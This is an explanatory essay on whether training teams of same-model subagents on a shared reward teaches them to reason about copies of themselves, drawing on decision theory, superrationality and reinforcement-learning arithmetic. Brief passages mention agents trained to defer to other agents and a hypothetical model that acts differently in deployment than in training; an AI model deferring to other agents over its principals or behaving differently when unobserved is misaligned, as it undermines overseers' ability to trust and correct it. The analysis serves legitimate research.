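# Teams of Subagents Running One Model: Does Team Reward Teach Them to Reason About Copies of Themselves?

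## Teams made of one model, and the question their training raises

A large language model is a neural network that writes text. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It searches the web, edits files or runs programs, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the job. Long jobs are hard for a single agent because it can process only a limited amount of text at once and has to take its steps one after another. Developers therefore often split a job among several agents, and in many of these teams every agent runs the same model.

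### One task, eleven instances

In a literature search, for example, a user might ask for every clinical trial of a malaria vaccine published since 2000, with each trial's number of participants and main result. One running session of the model, the orchestrator, plans the work. It divides the trials by year of publication into ten batches and starts a subagent for each, giving it a list of databases to search and the columns its table should have. The subagents work at the same time. Each reads perhaps fifty pages that no other subagent sees and returns a table of a few lines. The orchestrator merges the tables and removes duplicate trials. It may notice that no subagent searched conference reports and start another to search them. Then it writes the answer.

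Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product with this design. The lead agent there starts three to five subagents at once, waits for all of them to finish, and then decides whether it needs more. The subagents cannot coordinate with one another in the meantime, so the lead agent's instructions have to keep them apart. In early versions they sometimes didn't. When the lead agent asked for little more than research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. A situation like this, in which a team does best when its members choose differently, is one of anti-coordination. (In the evaluation that Anthropic published, the lead agent ran Claude Opus 4 and the subagents ran Claude Sonnet 4, so that particular team contained two models. The division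 of labour works the same way with one.)

An instance is one running session of a model. The search above begins with eleven instances that share the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights determine the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Two instances with the same weights are copies, even if their prompts differ.

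Copies of the same model still differ in several ways. The orchestrator's prompt contains the user's request, while a subagent's prompt contains one batch of years. Each instance also builds up its own context, which is everything it has read and written so far. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random, so even two instances with identical prompts can diverge within a sentence. Anthropic reports that this made its agents hard to debug, because the same prompt led to different decisions between runs. The weights therefore determine how likely a copy is to do something, but not what it does on a given occasion.

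### How training changes a team

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model a task and has it make several attempts, which differ because the model samples its output randomly. A checking program or another model scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, so no one has to tell the model which actions were good. The cycle repeats over many tasks.

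Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, identifies high-scoring attempts by comparing attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group (the original version also divides by the spread of the scores). Suppose the model tries the malaria search eight times, and three attempts score 1 and five score 0, for an average of 0.375. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a pointless search in a successful attempt. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

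An attempt by a team produces eleven transcripts rather than one, so the developer has to choose which scores to credit to which instances. A team reward is one score for the joint answer, credited to every trained instance that took part. In the example, all 33 transcripts from the three successful attempts get +0.625 each, and one of them may come from a subagent that invented a trial, if the orchestrator caught the error. An individual reward scores an instance's own payoff and is credited only to that instance. For a subagent, it could be the share of the trials in its batch that it found. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which agent's actions a success or failure should strengthen or weaken. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "credit diffusion" for the problem caused by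 crediting every agent alike.

The developer also chooses how many sets of weights to train. Under parameter sharing, all the agents use one set, so an update from any transcript changes every member of the team. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, a single policy acts as planner or worker depending on its system prompt. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) combines parameter sharing with a team reward for organisations of up to nine agents, whose members specialise through their contexts alone. Developers can also train roles separately, and *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares these isolated policies with shared ones. Outsiders often cannot find out how a company trains its agents. Zhang notes that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding products that run agents in parallel, does not disclose whether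 the companies train coordination at all.

Parameter sharing and a team reward together make a team harder to distinguish from a single agent. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (2025) derives a version of this result for agents that work in sequence. If every agent shares the weights and the final reward passes back to all of them, the learning problem is equivalent to training one model on one long transcript of all their outputs. Ten subagents working in parallel differ from that single model because none of them can read what the others are writing, so any subagent whose best move depends on a teammate has to guess what that teammate will do.

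### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Decision theorists have a standard game for guesses of this sort. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies each choose to cooperate or to defect, without communicating. The payoffs here come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on the forum LessWrong:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
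| Player cooperates | +1 for each | −1 for the player, +2 for the copy |
| Player defects | +2 for the player, −1 for the copy | 0 for each |

One of the note's versions concerns two market stalls, each of which can hold its price or cut it. If both hold, both profit. If only one cuts its price, it gets all the customers. A player that cooperates by holding its price gives up 1 point, and its copy gains 2.

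Let *a* be the probability that the copy cooperates if the player cooperates, and *b* the probability that the copy cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating is worth 2*a* − 1 on average and defecting is worth 2*b*, so cooperating is better only when *a* − *b* exceeds one half. The decision theories differ on what *a* and *b* should be.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best. The player's choice has no effect on the copy, so *a* and *b* are equal, and defecting is worth 1 point more whatever their value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation in this game "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the other player cooperates but does not help bring that about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, so it counts what the act reveals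 about the copy. If the player and the copy always choose the same act, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so cooperating is worth 1, defecting is worth 0, and EDT recommends cooperating.

Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches cooperation by different reasoning. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the player ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that her twin is running the same procedure. They compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to a sum even though neither affects the other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) offers the slogan "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares list it among the forerunners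 of FDT. Under UDT, an agent also chooses one policy for all its instances, and judges that policy as if it had not yet learned which situation it is in.

EDT and FDT agree about twins but disagree in some other cases. The usual example is an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the standard form of EDT, a person in that world should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Under FDT, as under CDT, they have no reason to abstain. The lesion does not run their decision procedure, so whether they have it does not depend on what they decide.

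The dispute between CDT and its rivals is decades old. Gibbard and Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1979 observed that each twin faces a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take just a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the second box. Critics of CDT point out that people who take only the closed box end up richer. Its defenders reply that a situation can reward irrationality.

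Random sampling complicates the textbook case. Suppose an instance knew for certain that copies like it cooperate 70 per cent of the time with this prompt. Its own draw would then give it no evidence about the other copy's draw. Both *a* and *b* would be 0.7, and EDT would recommend defecting, as CDT does. Suppose instead that it considered every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Cooperating would raise its estimate for the copy from one half to two thirds, and defecting would lower it to one third. This gap of one third is smaller than the half that cooperation needs at these payoffs. EDT recommends cooperation here only if the instance expects the rate to be near 0 or near 100 per cent, without knowing which. A reasoner who chooses the policy for both copies does best by always cooperating, because a policy that cooperates with probability *q* earns each copy 2*q* − *q*, or *q*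 points, on average.

The analysis above assumes that each instance receives its own payoff. If each received the team's total instead, that total would be 2 if both cooperated, 1 if only one did and 0 if neither did. Cooperating would add a point whatever the copy did, so a causal reasoner would cooperate too. Cooperation under a team reward is therefore weak evidence about how an instance reasons, and the twin prisoner's dilemma is useful mainly for telling kinds of reasoning apart.

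### Superrationality

The idea that similar reasoners should each choose as if for all of them is best known as superrationality, a name coined by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. His book *Metamagical Themas* (1985) reprints a June 1983 magazine column in which he put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends. Each sent in one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

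Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different counties both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and cooperation pays each player more, $57 rather than $19. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. Most of his friends were not superrational. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. Even the cooperators tended to have other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

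Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, traces the basic argument further back, to Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981. He also distinguishes two premises it can rest on: the players' common rationality, which Hofstadter's column relied on, and their similarity, which a game master could establish by telling them that they think alike about strange problems. Copies of a language model fit the similarity premise much better, because even if they reason badly, they will tend to do so in the same way.

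Similarity is a problem when the players need to act differently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, an oil trillionaire's institute offers twenty people a billion dollars, but pays only if exactly one of them sends a telegram to claim it. If all twenty reach the same definite answer, nobody wins. The best rule they can share is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if it lands on one chosen face, which produces a single claimant a little more than a third of the time. Subagents given the same vague instruction face a milder version of this problem, which an orchestrator can avoid by giving each a different batch.

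### Two ways to model a teammate as a copy

One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, came close to the superrational argument and then defected. He assumed that everybody thought the way he did. Since he felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, he concluded that six or seven of the twenty players would cooperate, which was nearly exact. He then calculated that defecting against that many cooperators would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter remarks that Buresh had used his own brain to simulate other people's.

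Buresh's method is self-simulation, in which a player predicts a copy by working out what it would do itself with the copy's prompt and information. This is ordinary prediction from an unusually good source. The player treats the forecast as a fixed fact about the world and picks the best reply to it. CDT allows this, and a causal reasoner with access to its own habits should do it.

In inference from one's own choice, the player treats the decision it is about to make as evidence of what the copy will decide, so its forecast changes with the option it is considering. In the notation above, *a* and *b* then have different values, and the player cooperates if the gap between them is large enough. Under self-simulation, *a* and *b* are the same probability, so the player defects. An EDT agent makes the inference from its own choice directly. FDT and UDT agents reach a similar result by treating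 the copy's output and their own as the same output.

In the malaria search, self-simulation and inference from one's own choice are hard to tell apart. A subagent responsible for 2010 to 2014 finds a trial that appeared online in December 2014 and in print in March 2015. The subagent with the next batch may find it too. Using self-simulation, the first subagent works out what it would do if given its neighbour's prompt, predicts that the neighbour will use the print date, and leaves the trial out. Using inference from its own choice, it considers using the print date, takes that as a sign that its neighbour will do the same, sees that the trial would then appear exactly once, and adopts the rule. The table is the same either way, so an observer who saw only the table could not tell which kind of reasoning the subagent had used, or whether it had simply learned to use print dates without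 thinking about its neighbour.

### The question and three answers to it

If developers train a team of copies on one reward for the joint outcome, does the training teach each instance to treat its teammates as copies and to infer their choices from its own?

One answer is yes, because each update changes every copy at once, so training on the team's score favours instances that choose as if for all of them. The opposing answer is that training favours causal reasoning, because the algorithm rewards whichever attempt did better against teammates whose behaviour was already given, which teaches an instance to treat its copies' choices as fixed. The third answer is that training produces learned cooperative habits and conventions, such as a standard way of dividing up a search, that make a team work well without any member reasoning about the others.

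## The case that team rewards favour reasoning about copies

The argument that team rewards favour reasoning about copies starts from the subagents' shared weights. If training makes one subagent more likely to record a trial by its print date, it makes every copy in the same situation more likely to do so, and the team reward depends on their combined results.

### The update sums over every instance

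Let R be the team's score on one attempt and J the average of R over everything the team might do. In an attempt, *n* instances with contexts x₁ to xₙ produce outputs y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of these outputs, times the probabilities of outside events such as search results, which the weights do not affect. To find how J changes with the weights, one uses the fact that the derivative of a probability P is P times the derivative of log P. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives

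∇J = average of R × [∇ log π(y₁ | x₁) + … + ∇ log π(yₙ | xₙ)]

Here π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to output yᵢ in context xᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the change in the weights that makes this output more likely. In practice, the developer runs the team many times and, after each run, makes every instance's output more likely in proportion to the team's score. Subtracting an average score first reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

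Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *General learned delegation by clones*, derive this formula for a root agent that can start clones of itself, and use it to train a four-billion-parameter model. In their example, the root must find the first three digits of 612² + 99³ + 16⁵. It gives one power to each of three clones, has a fourth clone add the results, and answers 239. The root and all four clones receive credit for the correct answer. Every term in the formula's sum refers to the same weights, so giving each clone the team's reward follows the gradient of the team's expected score.

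This is why the view's supporters see a link with superrationality. Oesterheld states one version of the superrational argument as "by our choice we determine what the rational choice is for all participants". That is a contentious claim about rationality when applied to a player in Hofstadter's game, but it is literally true of a training step on shared weights, because the step changes what every copy will do.

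The formula for individual rewards looks almost the same. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives a version for agents with a shared policy, which multiplies the terms for each agent's actions by that agent's own return minus a baseline. If the returns differ between agents, this leaves out any effect of one agent's action on another's return. For example, if an action loses the agent that takes it 1 point and gains a teammate 2, the update for that action includes the loss but not the gain. The two formulas give the same update on average when no agent affects another's payoff, but they push the policy in opposite directions in the prisoner's dilemma.

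Real training departs from the formula in at least two ways. First, the instances do not contribute equally to the sum. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* measured how much of the update came from each role in a maths team with one shared policy. The workers accounted for between 5 and 15 per cent, though their share would have been 60 per cent if every call had contributed equally. The synthesizer, which combines the results, accounted for between 30 and 76 per cent, against an equal share of 20. It can read what the workers wrote, so it has less need than they do to guess what a copy will do. At every checkpoint the researchers sampled, the role that would benefit least from reasoning about copies contributed more to the update than the workers did.

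In the other departure, which is deliberate, Li and colleagues drop a clone from the update if it returns no readable answer. Otherwise, a clone that gets stuck in a loop still receives credit if the root recovers and answers correctly. When they trained without any correction for this, five of eight runs ended worse than they began, and the other three were unstable. They acknowledge that dropping clones biases the update away from the true gradient of the team's score, so the method that worked optimises that score only approximately.

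### The prisoner's dilemma under each reward

Suppose each copy cooperates with probability *p* in the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. The team reward is the sum of the two copies' payoffs.

| Reward | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting | Better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2*p* − 1 | 2*p* | defecting |
| Team total | 1 + *p* | *p* | cooperating |

The lead is the same at every value of *p*, so training keeps pushing the model in the same direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* works through the individual reward for a model that cooperates 90 per cent of the time. Its cooperating attempts average 0.8 points, its defecting attempts 1.8, and all its attempts together 0.9. Cooperating therefore has an advantage of −0.1 and defecting one of +0.9, so the update makes defection more common. This continues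 even though the model's average score falls towards zero along with *p*. When the reward is the team's total, the same model averages 1.9 when it cooperates, 0.9 when it defects and 1.8 overall. Cooperating now has an advantage of +0.1 and defecting one of −0.9, and the average score rises along with *p*.

A commenter on the note makes the same point, recommending a team's aggregate reward for improving a model's average performance against itself. The commenter adds that laboratories "probably" use one in subagent training, but this is a guess, since the laboratories have not disclosed their methods.

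Larger teams widen the gap between the two rewards. Oesterheld describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players can either cooperate, adding $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, adding $5 to her own. A player who counts only her own payoff gains $5 by defecting. If every player were credited with the group's total, cooperating would add $38 to it and defecting $5, so cooperating would be better by $33.

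Even individual rewards can favour cooperation if developers select among whole models. If one model cooperates 90 per cent of the time in the twin game and another 10 per cent, their copies earn 0.9 and 0.1 points on average. Defecting attempts score better within each model, but a developer who kept the model with the higher average would keep the more cooperative one. Another comment on the note makes this argument by analogy with competing populations in biology. It also raises the question of whether selection between models would be stronger or weaker than the pressure within each, which nobody in the thread can answer. Developers compare a few candidate models before release, while the gradient acts at every step of training.

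Ordinary individual rewards favour defection partly because the copies sample their choices independently. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, imagines fixing the randomness so that both copies always make the same choice. Cooperating would then earn 1 and defecting 0, so an individual reward would favour cooperation. The commenter concedes that nobody trains models this way in practice. A team reward favours cooperation in this game even when the copies sample independently.

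### Ten subagents and one check

The prisoner's dilemma is a little too easy under a team reward, because cooperating adds a point whatever the copy does. A better test is a task in which the right action depends on what the copies do.

Suppose ten subagents are editing different parts of a program, and all the parts depend on one software library that may have changed. Any subagent can check the library, but each check takes time and computation, which lowers the team's reward by 1 point. The team gains 10 points in total if at least one of them checks. The subagents cannot communicate and have no instructions about who should check. Suppose also, for the moment, that nothing in their prompts distinguishes one from another.

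If all ten check, the team gains 10 and spends 10. If none checks, it gains nothing and spends nothing. Both rules are worth 0. If each subagent checks with probability *q*, the chance that nobody checks is (1 − *q*)¹⁰ and the average number of checks is 10*q*, so the team's average score is

V(*q*) = 10 × [1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰] − 10*q*

This is highest where (1 − *q*)⁹ = 0.1, which gives *q* ≈ 0.23. The team then makes a little more than two checks and scores about 7 on average, though about 8 per cent of the time no member checks.

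| Probability that each subagent checks | Team's average score | What one subagent adds by checking, given the others' probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +9 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | +2.9 |
| 0.23 | 7.0 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

Training on the team's score would move the policy towards 0.23 from either side. If the subagents check too rarely, attempts in which one more of them checks tend to score higher, so the update makes checking more common. If they check too often, the reverse happens.

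An instance could also reach this policy by reasoning about what would happen if all ten instances decided the way it does. Always checking and never checking both score 0, so it would work out the best probability in between. This requires evaluating a policy rather than a single act, as in FDT and UDT. If the instances instead predicted their copies' choices as definite acts, the team could score 0. They would all check if they all expected nobody else to, and none would check if they all expected the others to.

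The strongest reason to think training would favour the reasoning over a simple habit of checking about a quarter of the time is that tasks vary. If each check took 3 points off the team's score instead of 1, the best probability of checking would fall to about 0.13. A team that worked this out would score about 3.6, while one that kept to the old habit would score about 2.5. With only three subagents and the original 1-point deduction, the best probability would be about 0.68, and the old habit would score 4.7 against a possible 7.6. An instance that reads the team size and the deduction in its prompt, then asks what rule would suit everyone in its position, can do well on its first attempt at a new task, whereas the habit has to be relearned for each task. Over thousands of varied tasks, that would favour the general method, provided the instances can carry it out and the tasks often have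 this structure. Both conditions are open to doubt. An orchestrator could also tell one subagent to check, which would score 9.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a general theorem behind the example. It covers games in which all players receive the same payoff and players in equivalent positions use the same strategy. If no small change to the shared strategy would improve the team's score, then no single player can improve it by switching to any other strategy, however different. This makes the shared strategy a Nash equilibrium. The last column of the table shows this at 0.23, where a subagent gains nothing by departing from the rule on its own.

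A Nash equilibrium is not always the best rule for a team to share, as an example from the literature with two driverless taxis shows. Two large groups of passengers are waiting, one to go home and one to go to work, and each group needs both taxis. The team scores 1 if the taxis pick the same group and 0 if they split up. If both toss a coin, they score 0.5 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither taxi can do better by changing its rule alone, but it is the worst rule they can share. If each independently chose the home group 60 per cent of the time, they would average 0.52, and if both always chose it, they would score 1. A taxi that considers only its own action therefore has no reason to change, while one that considers what would happen if both leaned the same way does. Training on shared weights would also move the taxis away from the coin toss. The example is fragile,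 though, because once one taxi leans slightly towards the home group, the other has a reason to follow even if it takes its partner's behaviour as given.

In another example from the same paper, ten robots score 1 if all of them choose action A, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses B and the other nine choose C, and 0 otherwise. Copies with no way of telling themselves apart would reach the second outcome only about 39 per cent of the time, even if each chose B with the ideal probability of one in ten. The best rule they can share is therefore to choose A. To see why it shouldn't aim for the slightly higher score, a robot has to take into account that its teammates are copies.

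Copies often do have something that tells them apart. If the ten subagents' prompts number them from one to ten, a single shared policy can use the rule "check if you are number one", which scores 9. Emmons and colleagues describe choosing such rules behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing which position one will occupy, and they expect this situation to be common when AI systems use the same learned parameters. UDT recommends choosing in a similar way. But once subagents have learned such a rule, they can follow it without thinking about why it works.

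### Strengthening reasoning the model already has

So far the argument has concerned which policies score well. To show that team rewards also favour reasoning about copies, its supporters need a premise about what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins. By then, a language model has been trained on Hofstadter, the literature on Newcomb's problem and many forum arguments about both, and it can produce several kinds of reasoning about a copy when asked. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of what the model already produces. If training discourages defection against copies, it may strengthen whichever reasons for cooperating the model is most likely to give.

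This argument appears in a short exchange beneath the Kimi note. One commenter expects AI companies to have strong commercial reasons to make their systems coordinate well with each other. Another replies that "son-of-CDT", the kind of agent a causal reasoner would build, would be enough to meet that need. A causal reasoner that designs an agent affects how all the agent's future copies behave, so it would have them cooperate with one another where that served its purposes. The agent would not need a general view that its choices are evidence about other agents' choices.

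The commenter replies that multi-agent training that pushes a model away from defecting in such situations probably also pushes it away from CDT and towards UDT, FDT or EDT, because these are "the main alternatives in the AI's ‘prior’" that support cooperation. This prior is the mixture of ways of reasoning that the model is disposed to use before the training begins. Son-of-CDT is rarer than any of the three, and the commenter thinks training is unlikely to land on it. The comment describes this as the mechanism of the note's experiment in reverse, since training Kimi towards defection there made it more sympathetic to CDT.

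There is some evidence that models can produce non-causal reasoning. In the Kimi note's tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked for their favourite decision theory. In the published transcript from the first step of training, Kimi begins with the standard argument for defection, then recalls superrationality and ends by cooperating. One commenter doubts that such answers reveal a real preference, and suggests that models say what they expect their questioner wants to hear. That objection matters less here, because the argument requires only that the model can produce non-causal reasoning in the right situations, whatever its motive.

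The weaker premise is that the non-causal theories are the main alternatives. The second commenter replies that developers could easily teach a model to consider a situation from its developer's perspective, or to do whatever its developer would score highly. Either would support cooperation with copies, and both are much more common in a language model's ordinary work than the twin prisoner's dilemma is. A subagent fixing a program has little reason to think of Newcomb's problem. The argument from available alternatives is most persuasive for tasks that look like the puzzles in the decision theory literature, which are probably a small part of what any laboratory trains on.

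### The same reward for different reasoning

The gradient formula multiplies the team's score by the log-probability of everything an instance wrote, including any reasoning it wrote before acting. An argument that leads to a good action therefore becomes more likely along with the action. But the score depends on the team's result, so two arguments that lead to the same action receive the same credit on average.

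Suppose a model produces 100 transcripts in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In 30 it cooperates because it reasons that its copy will choose as it does. In another 30 it cooperates because it thinks it should help a teammate. In the remaining 40 it argues that defection is better whatever the copy does, and defects. Training on the team's total score makes both kinds of cooperating transcript more common, because cooperating earns the team an expected 1 point more than defecting. If training eliminated defection and nothing else distinguished the two kinds, each would end up at about half. Reasoning about copies would have grown from 30 per cent to 50, as the argument from available alternatives predicts, but only because it was already common. If the model had started with 58 transcripts about helping a teammate and 2 about copies, the same reward would have produced a helpful model that rarely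 thought about copies.

Other ways to reach the same score need even less thought. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents. Deferring can help a team when the orchestrator gives sensible instructions, and an agent can do it without considering whether the orchestrator is a copy. Causal reasoning can also work, since the theorem of Emmons and colleagues implies that a causal reasoner that cared about the team's total would have no reason to depart on its own from the best shared rule in the checking task.

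A model could also use FDT and still act like a causal reasoner throughout training. The Redwood Research commenter imagines a model that always uses FDT to maximise its reward, and notices that its actions give it evidence about its surroundings in deployment but not in training. The developer could not tell such a model from a causal reasoner by its training scores. Training can favour one kind of reasoning over another only on tasks where they lead to different actions. Under a team reward, both kinds of reasoner cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so training on it favours neither.

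## The case that training favours causal reasoning

The update for a team reward credits every trained instance whose output affected the score. But a model's weights can also affect its reward in ways the update doesn't credit. For example, the model may face a copy that is playing for its own payoff, or people who know its habits and have adjusted to them. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the model's possible actions while holding the behaviour of the copy or the people fixed, as a causal reasoner does.

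### What a learner can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with self-driving cars. Suppose a car picks at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful days have fewer accidents, presumably enough to make up for the longer journeys, so the car learns to drive carefully. Once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys get even longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment could not have revealed this drawback, because other drivers are responding to the cars' policy, not to how one car drives on one day.

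The paper calls a situation like this a Newcomblike decision process. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike process, they can also depend directly on the policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills the closed box with probability *p*, which is also the probability that the policy one-boxes (takes only that box). One-boxing then earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 for any *p*. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when it always one-boxes.

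The proofs concern value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward that follows each action and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate, and it ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimates, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Under any other policy, its estimates would eventually favour a different action, and it would move away. The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to two-box every time. Such a learner therefore cannot settle on one-boxing, although one-boxing would earn it a reward of 10 instead of 5.

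Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best ones. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper published in 1976, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the man. If Death can predict the man's policy but not the result of a coin toss, tossing a fair coin is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Philosophers disagree about whether rational choices must be ratifiable.

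The theorem depends on exploration. A learner that stops trying an action may never learn that it is better, and Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions such a learner keeps taking must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always one-boxes. Something similar could happen to a language model that one-boxes almost every time before training starts. If it one-boxes in all of its attempts, they all score the same and the update is zero.

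A learner may also never settle on a strategy. In one of the paper's simulations, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move as often as they did. They gained 1 point for a win and lost 10 for a loss. The learners kept switching from one favourite move to another, and for some, each round of switches took longer than the last.

The paper leaves policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, to future work. These methods include GRPO, so the theorem does not cover the way developers usually train language models. But policy gradients also push towards causal reasoning in simple cases, such as Newcomb's problem, where the arithmetic is short.

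### Newcomb's problem under a policy gradient

A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* proposes a reward of 10*p* − *x*. Here *p* is again the policy's probability of one-boxing, and *x* is 1 if this attempt one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. The 10*p* term represents the predictor's reward for the model's tendency to one-box, and the −*x* term represents what the model gives up by leaving the second box.

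| | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a one-boxing attempt | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Score of a two-boxing attempt | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Average score | 7.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Advantage of one-boxing | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Advantage of two-boxing | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

All the attempts in a group come from the same weights, so they share the same *p*, and 10*p* cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average, leaving only −*x*. Two-boxing therefore gets the positive advantage in every column, and the update lowers *p*, which lowers the average score.

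The average score is 9*p*, so raising *p* by 0.01 would raise it by 0.09. The model would leave the second box slightly more often, which lowers the score by 0.01, and the predictor would fill the closed box slightly more often, which raises it by 0.10. The policy gradient includes only the first of these effects, because comparisons within a group can't show what the score would have been at a different *p*.

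The twin prisoner's dilemma under an individual reward has the same form. At the payoffs used earlier, an attempt earns 2*p* − *x* on average, where *x* is now 1 for cooperating, and the update again reflects only the −*x*. Under a team reward, each copy is credited with *p* + *x*. Raising *p* by 0.01 raises the average total by 0.02, and the updates from the two copies account for all of this, 0.01 each. Another comment on the note gives much the same general condition, that causal behaviour is favoured when copies of a policy influence its reward in several ways and training acts on only some of them.

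Some readers of the note found it hard to believe that a working algorithm would lower the average score, and one called the result "brain damage". The reply was that the algorithm improves the policy's score against fixed opponents, not its average score against copies of itself, and that the final policy scores higher than the original against any fixed opponent. The readers did not settle whether to call this a flaw. Either way, developers might not notice it. In realistic training, according to the replies, the model would also be getting better at its main task, so the overall score could rise while cooperation between copies declined.

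*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) partly fills the gap left by the 2021 theorem. It studies a closely related problem, in which a policy changes the environment it operates in, as a recommender system changes its users. It calls a policy stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, which is close to being ratifiable. It proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions, even when the learner takes gradient steps instead of fully optimising each time. In the example above, the stable policy is to two-box, which scores 0, while the best policy scores 9. The proofs concern small, smoothly varying decision problems with an extra term in the objective to help the method converge, so they support the arithmetic but do not show that a language model would behave this way.

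### Methods that escape the push

The algorithm can detect the missing 0.10 if it compares policies instead of actions. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, try slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and use the scores to estimate which way to change the policy. They prove that their method reaches the best policy, not just a stable one, under conditions that limit how strongly the environment reacts to the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites the theorem about ratifiable policies as a reason to evaluate policies directly.

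A commenter on the note suggests a more familiar method, evolution strategies, which makes many slightly altered versions of the weights and moves towards those that score well. If one version one-boxes 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, they average 5.4 and 3.6 in the example above, so the method favours one-boxing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, more cooperative versions score higher if each plays against an exact copy of itself, but a version that plays against a differently altered one only lowers its own score by cooperating. The commenters' impression is that the algorithms now used to train language models all compare actions, not policies.

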